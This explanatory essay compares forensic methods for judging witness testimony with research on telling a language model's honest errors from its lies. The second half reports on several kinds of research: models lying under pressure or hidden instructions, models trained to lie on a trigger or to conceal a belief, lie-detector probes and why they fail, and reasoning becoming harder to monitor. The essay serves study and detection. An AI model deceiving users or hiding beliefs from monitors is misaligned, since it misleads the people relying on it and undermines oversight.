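Some experts ask a witness to invent a story, then compare it with the disputed account. The court also warned that this comparison, though it can help test for lying, cannot rule out suggestion, because suggestibility is not a fixed trait that shows up in every situation.

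Finally, other experts must be able to check the report. It has to state the hypotheses, explain which method tests which hypothesis, and separate findings from interpretation. The expert should normally audio-record the interview if the witness agrees. The *White paper on forensic child interviewing* (Korkman, Otgaar and colleagues, 2024), by researchers from the European Association of Psychology and Law, also recommends testing hypotheses and recording interviews, partly so that others can see how a child's account developed.

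### A detailed statement with a doubtful history

Suppose the police give an expert the secretary's longer statement, the one with the umbrella and the spilled coins, along with the following history, which is invented for this example.

- **Day 1:** On the morning after the theft, a police officer questions the staff. The secretary says she went home at five and saw nothing.
- **Day 6:** The bookkeeper says to her at lunch, "Didn't you go back for your umbrella? You must have walked right past him." She replies that perhaps she did.
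- **Day 15:** The head teacher, who suspects the caretaker, asks her whether he had the box under his arm. She thinks so.
- **Day 36:** She gives the police her full statement.

A colleague also remembers that the caretaker dropped a tin of raffle money on the same stairs at the summer fair, and that the secretary helped him collect the coins.

The statement scored well on the criteria in the first section. The expert finds no motive to lie, and when she asks the secretary to make up a similar incident, the result is short and vague, so she rejects invention. But she cannot reject suggestion, because two people supplied parts of the story before the secretary told it, and nobody recorded those conversations. She cannot reject transfer either, because the most convincing detail, the spilled coins, may be a real memory of the summer fair.

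The expert should report that the statement does not establish that the secretary saw the theft. She should not report that the secretary is mistaken, and she has no grounds for calling her a liar.

Suppose instead that the secretary had texted her sister on the evening of the theft: "Just helped the caretaker pick up coins all over the stairs. Why has he got the cash box?" Neither the bookkeeper nor the head teacher had spoken to her yet, so suggestion by them could not explain the message, and a transferred memory would be unlikely on the same evening. The expert could now reject both explanations, even though the police statement and its CBCA score would be identical.

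### When experts stop at content

Köhnken and colleagues complain that many practitioners use CBCA as a lie detector. These practitioners treat every statement as either true or a lie, add up the criteria as if on a checklist, and stop at the score. An account produced by suggestion then passes as credible if it has enough detail. Köhnken and colleagues insist that the expert examine the statement's history before deciding whether to use CBCA. If an earlier interviewer questioned the witness badly and only a summary of that interview survives, the expert should not use it.

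They do not measure how often experts make this mistake. They cite a survey in which professionals correctly answered 55% of questions about research on child sexual abuse, compared with 44% for laypeople. The result suggests gaps in training but does not show how many experts skip the history.

Reading the file can also create bias. Schemmel, Steinhagen and colleagues (2020), in *How Information on a Motive to Lie Influences CBCA-Based Ratings*, describe an earlier experiment in which raters received background information that either supported or discredited the witness. The two groups' CBCA ratings differed by 0.83 standard deviations. In their own experiment, 300 people, nearly all students, read a harassment complaint. Information about a motive to lie did not affect their ratings of its content, but among those who read a version of medium or low quality, it reduced the share who believed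 the complaint from about 80% to 50%.

Neither experiment involved information about suggestion, and trained experts may resist such influences better than students. Still, an expert who knows that a child has been through several leading interviews might unknowingly score the child's account lower. A second rater who has not seen the file could score the transcript as a check.

### The dispute over the null hypothesis

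In *Die Methode der forensischen Glaubhaftigkeitsbegutachtung im deutschen Sprachraum*, a 2024 expert report by specialists in psychiatry, psychology and law, Fegert, Gerke and colleagues criticise the null hypothesis used in the German approach and the way courts use it. They acknowledge that the 1999 ruling improved the quality of assessments, and they do not want to abolish the analysis of content or suggestion.

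A researcher who tests a null hypothesis statistically decides in advance how often she is willing to reject it wrongly, but an expert who interprets one witness's statement cannot calculate such an error rate. Fegert and colleagues argue that the term "null hypothesis" therefore makes a qualitative judgment seem more precise than it is, and that it encourages a yes-or-no answer. If any doubt remains, the assumption that the statement is untrue stands, and a court may mistake this for a finding that it *is* untrue. The expert has then in effect decided the case, which is a reasonable worry because Iffland and colleagues report that judges usually base their verdicts on the psychologist's opinion.

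The consequences can be serious for victims who have had therapy. According to Fegert and colleagues, experts often conclude that they cannot exclude suggestion simply because a witness attended psychotherapy or counselling. Until recently, police routinely advised victims to go without therapy to avoid compromising their testimony. In the Lügde case, in which men abused many children in a caravan, police tried to persuade carers not to seek counselling or treatment for the children, even though the children had symptoms.

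The German government has rejected such advice. It says that therapy does not generally reduce the value of testimony and that victims should start treatment whenever they need it. A court only has to mention the therapy in its judgment and take it into account.

Suppose that 100 people testify after undocumented therapy, and that 90 of them are right. If the expert cannot exclude suggestion in any case, she reaches the same conclusion about all 100. A court that takes this to mean the testimony is untrue will be wrong in 90 cases. A criminal court might still have to acquit each defendant, because it must resolve reasonable doubt in the defendant's favour. Compensation and family courts have other purposes and standards of proof, and Fegert and colleagues object that the method has spread to them without enough adjustment. The Federal Social Court, for instance, decided in 2016 that experts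 in compensation cases need no special reminder that a lower standard of proof applies.

Renate Volbert of the Psychologische Hochschule Berlin, who has worked with Steller on the method since the 1990s, published a reply with eight colleagues in 2025. In its title, they accuse the report of "false premises" and of missing an opportunity. Fegert's side answered with *Der Bundesgerichtshof (BGH) ging bei der Bewertung der Treffsicherheit der Glaubhaftigkeitsbegutachtung* (2025). In the full title, they say the BGH also relied on false premises when it assessed the method's accuracy.

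There is a good case for keeping the method's basic logic. An expert can rule out explanations one by one without statistics, as a doctor rules out illnesses, so a badly chosen name does not make the reasoning invalid. The 1999 ruling also tells experts to consider only realistic explanations. An expert who treats any therapy as possible suggestion, without asking what happened in it, breaks that rule.

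Suggestive questioning can also lead to false reports of abuse. Korkman, Otgaar and their co-authors, who include Volbert, list cases where this happened in France, Italy, Norway, the Netherlands, Britain and the United States. One, in the Norwegian town of Bjugn, involved as many as 61 potential child victims. The researchers also warn that poor interviews can cause investigators to miss real abuse.

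The two sides disagree less about therapy than their tone suggests. Fegert and colleagues accept that a suggestive therapist can create false memories in patients who arrive with no continuous memory of a traumatic event. They consider this unlikely when a patient has always remembered the event and receives an established trauma therapy. They cite experiments on imagery rescripting, in which people imagine a distressing memory with a different ending. In one, students who did this recalled a stressful test about as accurately as a control group. But the events in such studies really happened, so the studies don't test whether therapy can create a memory of an event that never took place. Fegert and colleagues concede that nobody has yet proved or disproved that trauma therapy changes the content of memories.

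The distinction is also hard to apply in court. A woman who acquired a false memory in therapy may sincerely say she has always had it. An expert needs evidence from before the therapy, such as a diary, a message or a friend's recollection.

Fegert and colleagues propose letting victims give a confidential statement soon after an assault to a specialist, who would record it and store it securely. Victims could then start therapy and decide later whether to go to the police. The researchers also want therapists to document their questions, and experts to weigh the evidence on both sides and state how certain they are. Defenders of SVA have good reason to support early recording, because it would give the expert the history she needs. It would not help people who first speak about abuse in therapy, or decades after the event.

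### Comparing the explanations side by side

The analysis of competing hypotheses, which Richards Heuer developed for intelligence analysts at the CIA, can make an expert's weighing of the evidence more transparent. The analyst draws a grid with the explanations across the top and the evidence down the side, then considers how well each piece of evidence fits every explanation. The next table is such a grid for the secretary's case, without the text message.

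| Evidence | She saw the theft | Invention | Suggestion | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed statement with an admitted gap | Expected | Less likely | Possible | Expected |
| Said on day 1 that she saw nothing | Hard to explain | Possible | Expected | Expected |
| First mentioned the caretaker after others did | Possible | Possible | Expected | Possible |
| Helped pick up coins at the summer fair | Coincidence | Possible | Possible | Expected |

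The grid shows that the detail in the secretary's statement fits a transferred memory as well as it fits her having seen the theft, so it does little to decide between the two. An expert who considers only whether she saw the theft will be too impressed by that detail. Her denial on day 1 is more informative because it is hard to reconcile with her having seen the theft. Suggestion and transfer can also work together, since her colleagues' questions may have brought the summer fair to mind.

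The entries are still one person's judgments, and another expert might fill in the grid differently. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, describe the evidence for the technique as limited. They tested whether it would counteract adversarial allegiance, the tendency of experts to favour the side that hired them, in people playing the role of credibility experts. In an earlier study of legal decisions, *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making* (2020), participants did not apply the technique properly. They also showed no bias towards guilt with or without it, so the study could not show whether the technique reduces that bias. For now, the grid is useful mainly for exposing an expert's reasoning to criticism, since it has not been proven to improve that reasoning.

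### Can a false memory be reversed?

All these methods leave the witness's memory as it is. Oeberst, Wachendörfer and colleagues (2021), in *Rich false memories of autobiographical events can be reversed*, tried to undo false memories by prompting people to think about where the memories came from. They first suggested plausible childhood events, such as getting lost or being in a car accident, to 52 people over three interviews. *Unringing the bell* describes two levels of pressure. With minimal suggestion, the interviewers built rapport and said that the participants' parents had described the events. With massive suggestion, they also used guided imagery, praised any details and urged participants to try harder.

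By the third interview, 27% had a false memory or belief under minimal suggestion and 56% under massive suggestion. In the fourth session, the researchers explained that a memory can come from other sources, such as family stories or photographs, and in the fifth, that people can have false memories. They interviewed the participants after each explanation, and the rates fell to about 15% and 25%, the same as in the first interview. A year later, after the participants had learned the truth about the study, only 5% still had a false memory. True memories were more common throughout and changed less.

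Police officers and experts could use such prompts without knowing whether an event happened, whereas an interviewer can tell people directly that somebody misled them only if she knows it to be true. But a witness's response would not settle whether her memory is accurate. A witness who stands by her memory may still be wrong, since about half of the false reports remained after both explanations, going by the overall rates (15 of 27 percentage points and 25 of 56). One who withdraws it may have recognised a mistake, lost confidence in a true memory, or wanted to please the interviewer. The researchers could interpret the changes only because they knew which events were false.

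A later experiment also casts doubt on how widely the prompts work. In *Trained but still tricked*, Bücken, Riesthuis and colleagues (2025) had 294 people mark which childhood events they had experienced. A week later, the researchers falsely told them they had marked an event they had denied. Some participants then received active training in recognising the sources of memories, while the others did an unrelated task. Afterwards, 25.5% of the trained group and 25.2% of the control group reported a false belief or memory.

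Most of these reports were beliefs, and the two groups combined had only 11 false memories, so the experiment provides little evidence about vivid false memories. The source of the suggestion may also explain the result. Oeberst's participants could learn to distrust what their parents had supposedly said, but Bücken's thought that the information came from their own earlier answers. A witness who no longer remembers the conversations that shaped her account may be in a similar position to Bücken's participants.

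For an expert, the most valuable result of such a prompt may be a new fact about the statement's history. If the secretary recalls that the bookkeeper mentioned the umbrella first, the expert can ask the bookkeeper what she said.

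## Can the wording of a language model's false answer show whether it is a mistake or a lie?

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next word. Its false statements can be as detailed as the secretary's account of the theft. People who depend on its answers want to know whether it got something wrong or misled them. A researcher can often ask a model the same question again from a clean start, whereas an expert examining a witness has to reconstruct old conversations from people's memories.

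### What counts as a belief and a lie

Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether a language model believes anything in the human sense, so researchers who study lying use a working definition. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's belief as the answer it gives to a factual question when nothing pushes it to lie, provided its answers to related questions are consistent. A model lies if it makes a statement that differs from its belief in order to get someone to accept the statement as true. A model with a false belief is inaccurate but can still be honest.

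Suppose a visitor asks a tourist office's chatbot about the footbridge in Marwick, an invented town. The bridge opened in 1897, and no ferry ever ran there. The chatbot replies:

> The footbridge opened in 1894, after the old ferry sank in a winter storm.

In one version of this story, the model has learned nothing about the bridge and fills in details typical of such histories. In the other, the model normally answers 1897 when asked, but hidden instructions tell it to mislead visitors. The two replies are identical, so any rater or program that scores only the text must give them the same score. As with witnesses, a reader could do better than guessing only if ignorant and lying models tended to write different sentences.

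What separates the two cases is how the model answers when it has no instructions to mislead.

| Answers to neutral questions | Reply to the visitor | What the reply is |
|---|---|---|
| 1897 every time | 1894 | Lie |
| 1894 every time | 1894 | Sincere error |
| 1894, 1902, 1887 and so on | 1894 | Guess |
| 1894 every time | 1897 | Lie that happens to be true |

The word "hallucination" covers both sincere errors and guesses. A guess has no close equivalent in the table about the secretary, because the model neither believes the statement nor believes something that contradicts it. *AI Deception* (2025) discusses a proposal by Hicks and others to call such output "bullshit", in the philosophical sense of indifference to the truth.

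Definitions of lying also differ on intent. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) adapts a definition from the psychology of human deception and requires that the model deliberately try to mislead and make a claim it considers false. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, require only that the model make a false statement while believing it to be false. The taxonomy *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) includes false claims about the world among the objects of deception even when no goal lies behind them. A "deception rate" can therefore include honest mistakes, depending on the definition used.

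### Why false answers come out fluent and detailed

The model that has no information about the bridge could have answered that it didn't know. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare models to students who guess on a hard exam. They argue that training and testing both reward guessing over admitting uncertainty.

Hallucinations start in the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. Kalai and colleagues treat them as ordinary classification errors, arguing that a model will produce some incorrect statements if it cannot tell them from facts. For example, "The footbridge opened in 1894" and "The footbridge opened in 1897" are equally grammatical and plausible, so a model that has not learned the date cannot tell from the patterns of language which is true.

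Developers then grade models in a way that rewards guessing. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one or for "I don't know". A model that is 10% sure of a date would gain 0.1 points on average by guessing and nothing by abstaining. If tests deducted *k* points for a wrong answer, a guess with a probability *c* of being right would score *c* − *k*(1 − *c*) on average, which is positive only if *c* is above *k*/(1 + *k*). With a penalty of three points, the model should guess only if it is more than 75% sure. Kalai and colleagues want the makers of the leading tests to move towards this kind of scoring, because adding a few separate hallucination tests would leave the main incentive to guess in place.

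In a later stage of training, developers also adjust the model towards answers that human raters prefer. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so a plausible invention can be rated higher than an admission of ignorance. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) adds that raters like answers that agree with them.

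These pressures affect some of the features analysts look for in testimony. In people, admitted gaps in memory were the most promising sign of a sincere error. Grading that rewards guessing teaches a model not to admit gaps, so a model that doesn't know the answer may write like a person confidently making one up. The sunken ferry would count as an unexpected complication under CBCA, but the model needed no more effort to produce it than to produce the date.

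A model that says it doesn't know the answer isn't necessarily being honest either. Liars' Bench, a collection of honest and lying replies from four models, includes replies to users who have announced a harmful purpose. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) explains that the lie in these cases is the model's denial that it knows the answer.

### Does a lying model write differently?

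There is some evidence that wording can reveal a lie, at least when a language model has been told to play a guilty character. In *RogueAI* (Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026), a player questions two chatbots about an incident, such as an offensive email sent from a festival's account. Hidden instructions make one chatbot guilty and allow it to lie, while the other must always answer truthfully. Players completed 415 games during a three-day trial in Italian. The guilty chatbot gave shorter, more hedged and less helpful answers, and a simple rule based on such signs identified it 75.6% of the time. Players identified it 56.6% of the time, which is slightly better than guessing and close to the results of people who watched videos of true and false memories.

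The 75.6% figure probably overstates how much wording could reveal in the bridge example. The game always included a truthful chatbot that answered questions about the same incident, so the rule could compare the two, whereas the visitor has only one reply. The guilty chatbot also had a secret to protect. Its short answers may imitate how human liars hold back, a habit learned from human writing, but a model that only has to give a wrong date has little to hold back.

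Other research compares the wording of right and wrong answers. In *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right* (2026), models sorted classroom talk into categories and explained their reasoning. Software counted different types of words in the explanations, and the frequency of some types, including words about insight and causation, was related to whether the classification was correct. The paper also cites earlier findings that uncertain reasoning tends to be wordy and full of hedges.

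Hedges may therefore accompany both lies and uncertainty, so they don't help tell the two apart. Length might be a better clue, since the lying chatbots wrote less and uncertain models seem to write more. The students who described a road sign they had never seen also hedged and wrote at length. But the chatbot evidence comes from Italian dialogue and the evidence on uncertainty from written reasoning, with different models and tasks, so the comparison only suggests an experiment. That experiment would need both mistakes and lies in answer to the same questions, which neither of these model studies had.

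A model's style can itself look truthful, which is another problem for methods developed on human statements. Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, asked people and a language model to rewrite statements so that a lie classifier would change its verdict, with up to ten attempts and feedback after each. The model made 90.6% of the deceptive statements pass as truthful but only 4.2% of the truthful ones pass as deceptive, while people succeeded slightly more than half the time in both directions. The researchers measured features drawn from reality monitoring and other theories of deception, and concluded that the model makes generic changes that signal truth. A classifier trained on human statements might therefore classify a model's prose as truthful for reasons unrelated to its content.

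Researchers usually rely on the situation to label a model's false answers as mistakes or deception. The grading rules in *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) do not count ordinary factual and reasoning errors as deception unless there is evidence of deliberate misleading, and a contradiction alone is not enough. The automated auditor in *LH-Deception* (2025) checks for a plausible intention to gain an advantage. If the model faces a conflict in which deception would benefit it, such as a threat to its credibility, the auditor classifies any related falsehood as strategic.

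That second rule will label some honest mistakes as lies, since a model under pressure can also be wrong. Human judges showed a similar effect when they believed a harassment complaint less often after reading that the complainant had a reason to lie. The verdict also depends on how much context the auditor considers. GPT-4o's deception rate was 51% when auditors judged single turns and 64% when auditors considered the longer context, and the rate also rose for the other three models. The longer context may have helped auditors detect real deception, or it may only have shown them more possible motives.

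### Comparing the statement with the belief

MASK avoids this problem by asking the model what it believes. The benchmark contains 1,500 examples, each built around a simple factual claim, such as the US poverty rate in 2020, which was 11.4%. The procedure has three steps:

1. A "pressure prompt" gives the model a reason to misstate the fact. It might ask for a press statement that would benefit from a different number. In separate conversations, the researchers ask the model about the same fact three times without any pressure. If the claim has a yes-or-no answer, they add two indirect questions.
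2. A second language model reads the replies and records which version of the fact each one asserts. Vague replies such as "some people say" do not count as assertions.
3. A program compares the statement made under pressure with the belief, and the belief with the truth. The first comparison measures honesty and the second measures accuracy.

MASK counts a model as inaccurate but not lying if it gives the same false answer, 1894, under pressure and in every neutral conversation. Of the methods described here, MASK treats sincere errors most sensibly. If the neutral answers disagree, it records "no belief" rather than a lie, so a guess falls into neither category.

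Ren and colleagues tested 30 models that were current in early 2025. Among the ten they list, the share of examples on which a model lied ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power were more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). A test that scored only accuracy would have made the larger models look more honest. Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems, but the difference between accuracy and honesty still matters.

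When people checked 150 examples by hand, they agreed with MASK's automated verdict only 86.4% of the time. MASK also does not test for intent. It counts a statement as a lie if it conflicts with the model's belief and a false answer to the prompt would plausibly mislead someone.

Intent is harder to assume in another part of Liars' Bench. *Telling FIBS* (2026) describes models trained to answer true-or-false questions wrongly only when the prompt begins with a trigger, such as a male first name or a formal greeting. The models answer correctly without the trigger, which suggests that their wrong answers are lies. But Cooney and colleagues point out that the training may produce only a conditioned reflex, with no internal sign that the model is asserting something false. Similarly, someone who replies "fine" to "How are you?" out of habit is not always lying when they feel ill.

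The comparison also fails if the model lies in answer to the neutral question. Cooney and colleagues trained models to assume that the user is female and to deny this when asked. One of these models replied that it had no information about the user's gender, but when asked to translate the user's sentence "I went to the bakery" into French, it used the feminine form *allée*. An investigator who asked only the direct question would have recorded the denial as the model's belief. The indirect questions in MASK are meant to catch such cases, but the investigator has to think of a question that reveals the belief.

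### Asking the same question many times

Models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers in separate conversations. The amount of variation indicates how certain the model is. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) asked each question five times in a neutral setting to establish what they call the model's default belief.

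If the model answers 1894 with probability 0.9 each time, the chance that five answers are all 1894 is 0.9⁵, or 59%. If the probability is 0.5, the chance is only 3%. Five identical answers therefore make it unlikely that the model is guessing, while a mixture of years is good evidence that it is.

Repetition can show whether a model is uncertain, but not whether its answer is true. A model that has firmly learned the wrong date will repeat it as steadily as the right one, so a sincere error looks like knowledge. Repetition also misses a lie if the researcher leaves the instruction to mislead in place, because the model may then give the same false date every time. The two methods work best together because repeated neutral questions show whether the model has a belief, and the comparison shows whether its statement contradicts that belief.

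Most tests of lie detectors for language models first ask the model neutral questions and keep only those it answers correctly. Von Klinski and colleagues discarded questions on which the model's belief was false, and Cooney and colleagues did the same for their main set of prompted lies. This filtering makes sense because they wanted clear lies about facts the model had learned. But the published accuracy figures therefore come from tests without sincere errors, just as the main meta-analysis of CBCA left out suggested memories.

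### Reading a model's internal activity

While a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple classifier that turns these numbers into a score, such as how likely the current statement is to be a lie. Probes can in principle give two identical sentences different scores, because the calculations that produced the sentences may differ.

Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, found a difference between lies and mistakes inside Llama-3.1-8B, a small model. They told it to lie about simple facts, such as the capital of Australia. Before it wrote the first word, its middle layers already favoured "Sydney" or "Melbourne", and a few components called attention heads carried this preparation. When the researchers switched off 12 of the 1,024 heads, false answers fell to about the rate at which the model gets such questions wrong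 by mistake.

Many mistaken people would also answer "Sydney", so the same word can come from a mistake or a lie. But the experiment used questions that the model rarely got wrong and explicitly told it to lie, so it does not show that these heads would also be active when a model misleads someone without being told to.

Sincere errors are harder to recognise from inside the model. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) distinguishes hallucinations that have little connection to the subject from those that arise from a strong but misleading association. For example, a model that has often read about Marwick's town hall, which opened in 1894, may give that year for the bridge. The model makes this second kind of error through much the same internal process it uses to recall a true fact, and existing detectors are poor at telling the two apart. The secretary made a similar error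 about the spilled coins, a real detail that belonged to another day.

Missing a sincere error is a serious failure for a detector of falsehood, but not necessarily for a detector of lies, which should treat the error as honest. If internal activity reflects what a model recalls rather than what is true, a good probe might flag a lie but pass a date that the model misremembers. Researchers would have to include false beliefs in their tests to find out.

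Results on lies are already mixed. Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute tested four detectors. Two were probes, one of which used the model's internal activity as it answered the question "Did you lie?" The third used the probabilities the model assigned to its words, and the fourth was another language model that read the reasoning the model wrote before answering.

Researchers first tested four lie detectors on 31 models that had been instructed to lie, and all four did better on more capable models. They then trained 13 models to hide a behaviour, and checked in those models' written reasoning that each hidden belief was present. On these models, the typical balanced accuracy of the first three detectors fell from 0.81–0.85 to 0.50–0.65, where 0.50 is guessing. The fourth detector, which read the models' reasoning, reached 0.82, but partly because the researchers had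 selected models whose reasoning revealed the belief. They concluded that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes.

Von Klinski and colleagues investigated why probes fail. They collected 8,916 answers from three models that either answered normally or played characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted the model's default belief, even if it suited the character. In a harder test, both true and false answers followed the instruction to play a character, so a probe could no longer rely on the instruction to tell them apart. In a third test, only the false answer followed a formatting rule. For example, if the question was "What is 7 + 6?" and the answer had to be in square brackets, the options were "(13)" and "[11]".

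The table shows how well five of the probes ranked true answers above false ones in the largest of the three models, Llama 3.3 70B. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the probe ranked every false answer above every true one.

| What the probe learned from | Role-play | Role-play, same instruction for both answers | Formatting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements of simple facts | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
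| Characters with a reason to deceive | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| The question "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Truthful and dishonest replies to the same request | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| Simple facts, plus orders to answer wrongly (new probe) | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The first four probes had learned to associate truth with obeying instructions, since a model that answers truthfully is usually doing what people want. When obeying meant answering falsely, the probes favoured the obedient answer. CBCA raters make a similar error when they take a child's familiarity with sewing on a button as a sign that the child has done it.

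The new probe avoids this error because von Klinski and colleagues trained it on examples in which the obedient answer was false. They expect that other misleading associations remain, and they tested only short exchanges with models of modest size. The probe's scores show that it tracks a model's default belief better than earlier probes, but they don't measure intent. A speaker can contradict its own belief without deceiving anyone, as an actor does when playing a flat-earther on request.

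Developers are turning to methods that examine a model's internals, partly because written reasoning is becoming less informative. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) describes this shift at Anthropic. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic has also developed a way to translate a model's activations into readable text, introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). According to Lindsey, Anthropic now uses monitors based on tools of this kind, but the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

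When a probe finds no sign of a lie, that is particularly weak evidence of honesty. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* argues that proving the absence of deception would require knowing that nothing had been missed, and that even if 99.9% of a model were understood, the rest could still contain deception. So if a probe detects no lie in the tourist office's chatbot, the false date could be a sincere error, a guess, or a kind of lie that was missing from the probe's training data.

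### How far the comparison with witnesses holds

Models resemble witnesses in that neither detail nor confidence reveals what the speaker believes, and an investigator learns more from how the statement arose.

CBCA and reality monitoring assume that true accounts come from experience, but a language model's do not. Its correct statement that the bridge opened in 1897 and its incorrect one both come from text, not from experience of the bridge or the ferry. It could write the secretary's whole statement on request, including the umbrella, the coins and the forgotten coat, because it has learned the style of many people's accounts of real events, and the details in even its richest account may come from those people's memories.

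A model's nearest equivalent to an experience is information in the current conversation, such as a document or the record of an action it has just taken. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) describes one of the six types of example in MASK as giving the model private facts and encouraging it to tell the user something else. Because the facts are in the prompt, the researchers don't have to ask the model about its beliefs in these examples. If a model reports that it ran a test, a log of its actions can show whether it did, but witness cases seldom come with such a record.

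A model's beliefs may also be less stable than a person's. Von Klinski and colleagues cite research showing that a model's internal signs of truth depend on context and can change greatly over a long conversation. Some changes in belief resemble the effects of suggestion. Ren and colleagues excluded prompts that claimed "new evidence" for a falsehood, because a model might reasonably change its mind in response. Cooney and colleagues warn that role-play instructions can lead a model to sincerely adopt a false belief.

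The greatest advantage in investigating a model is being able to ask again. Each interview may change a witness's memory, as it did for the children who kept adding to the story of the thief, and no expert can restore the secretary's memory to what it was before the bookkeeper mentioned the umbrella. A model in a new conversation normally has no trace of the earlier questions, so a researcher can restore the conversation up to the false sentence, remove only the instruction to mislead, and see whether the date changes.

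Comparing a model's statement with its answer in a new conversation can mislead, though, if its beliefs depend on the conversation. Suppose the visitor had insisted for an hour that the bridge opened in 1894, until the model accepted it. In a new conversation the model would answer 1897, so an investigator would label its earlier statement a lie, although it was closer to an error the visitor had suggested. Cooney and colleagues therefore count a statement as a lie only if the model holds the contrary belief in the context where it makes the statement, whereas some earlier researchers accepted a contrary belief in any context. The stricter rule separates lies from mistakes better but is harder to apply. The investigator has to find out what the model believed at that moment, and asking it in the same conversation may produce the same false answer.

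The effects of training persist from one conversation to the next. If the tourist office had trained the model to say 1894 instead of instructing it to, the model would give that date in every neutral conversation, and its repeated answers would suggest a sincere error. The error might be sincere by then, since Cooney and colleagues note that a model trained to claim the sky is green may come to believe it. An investigator would need the training records to learn whether anyone meant to mislead visitors, and the intention they revealed would be the tourist office's rather than the model's.
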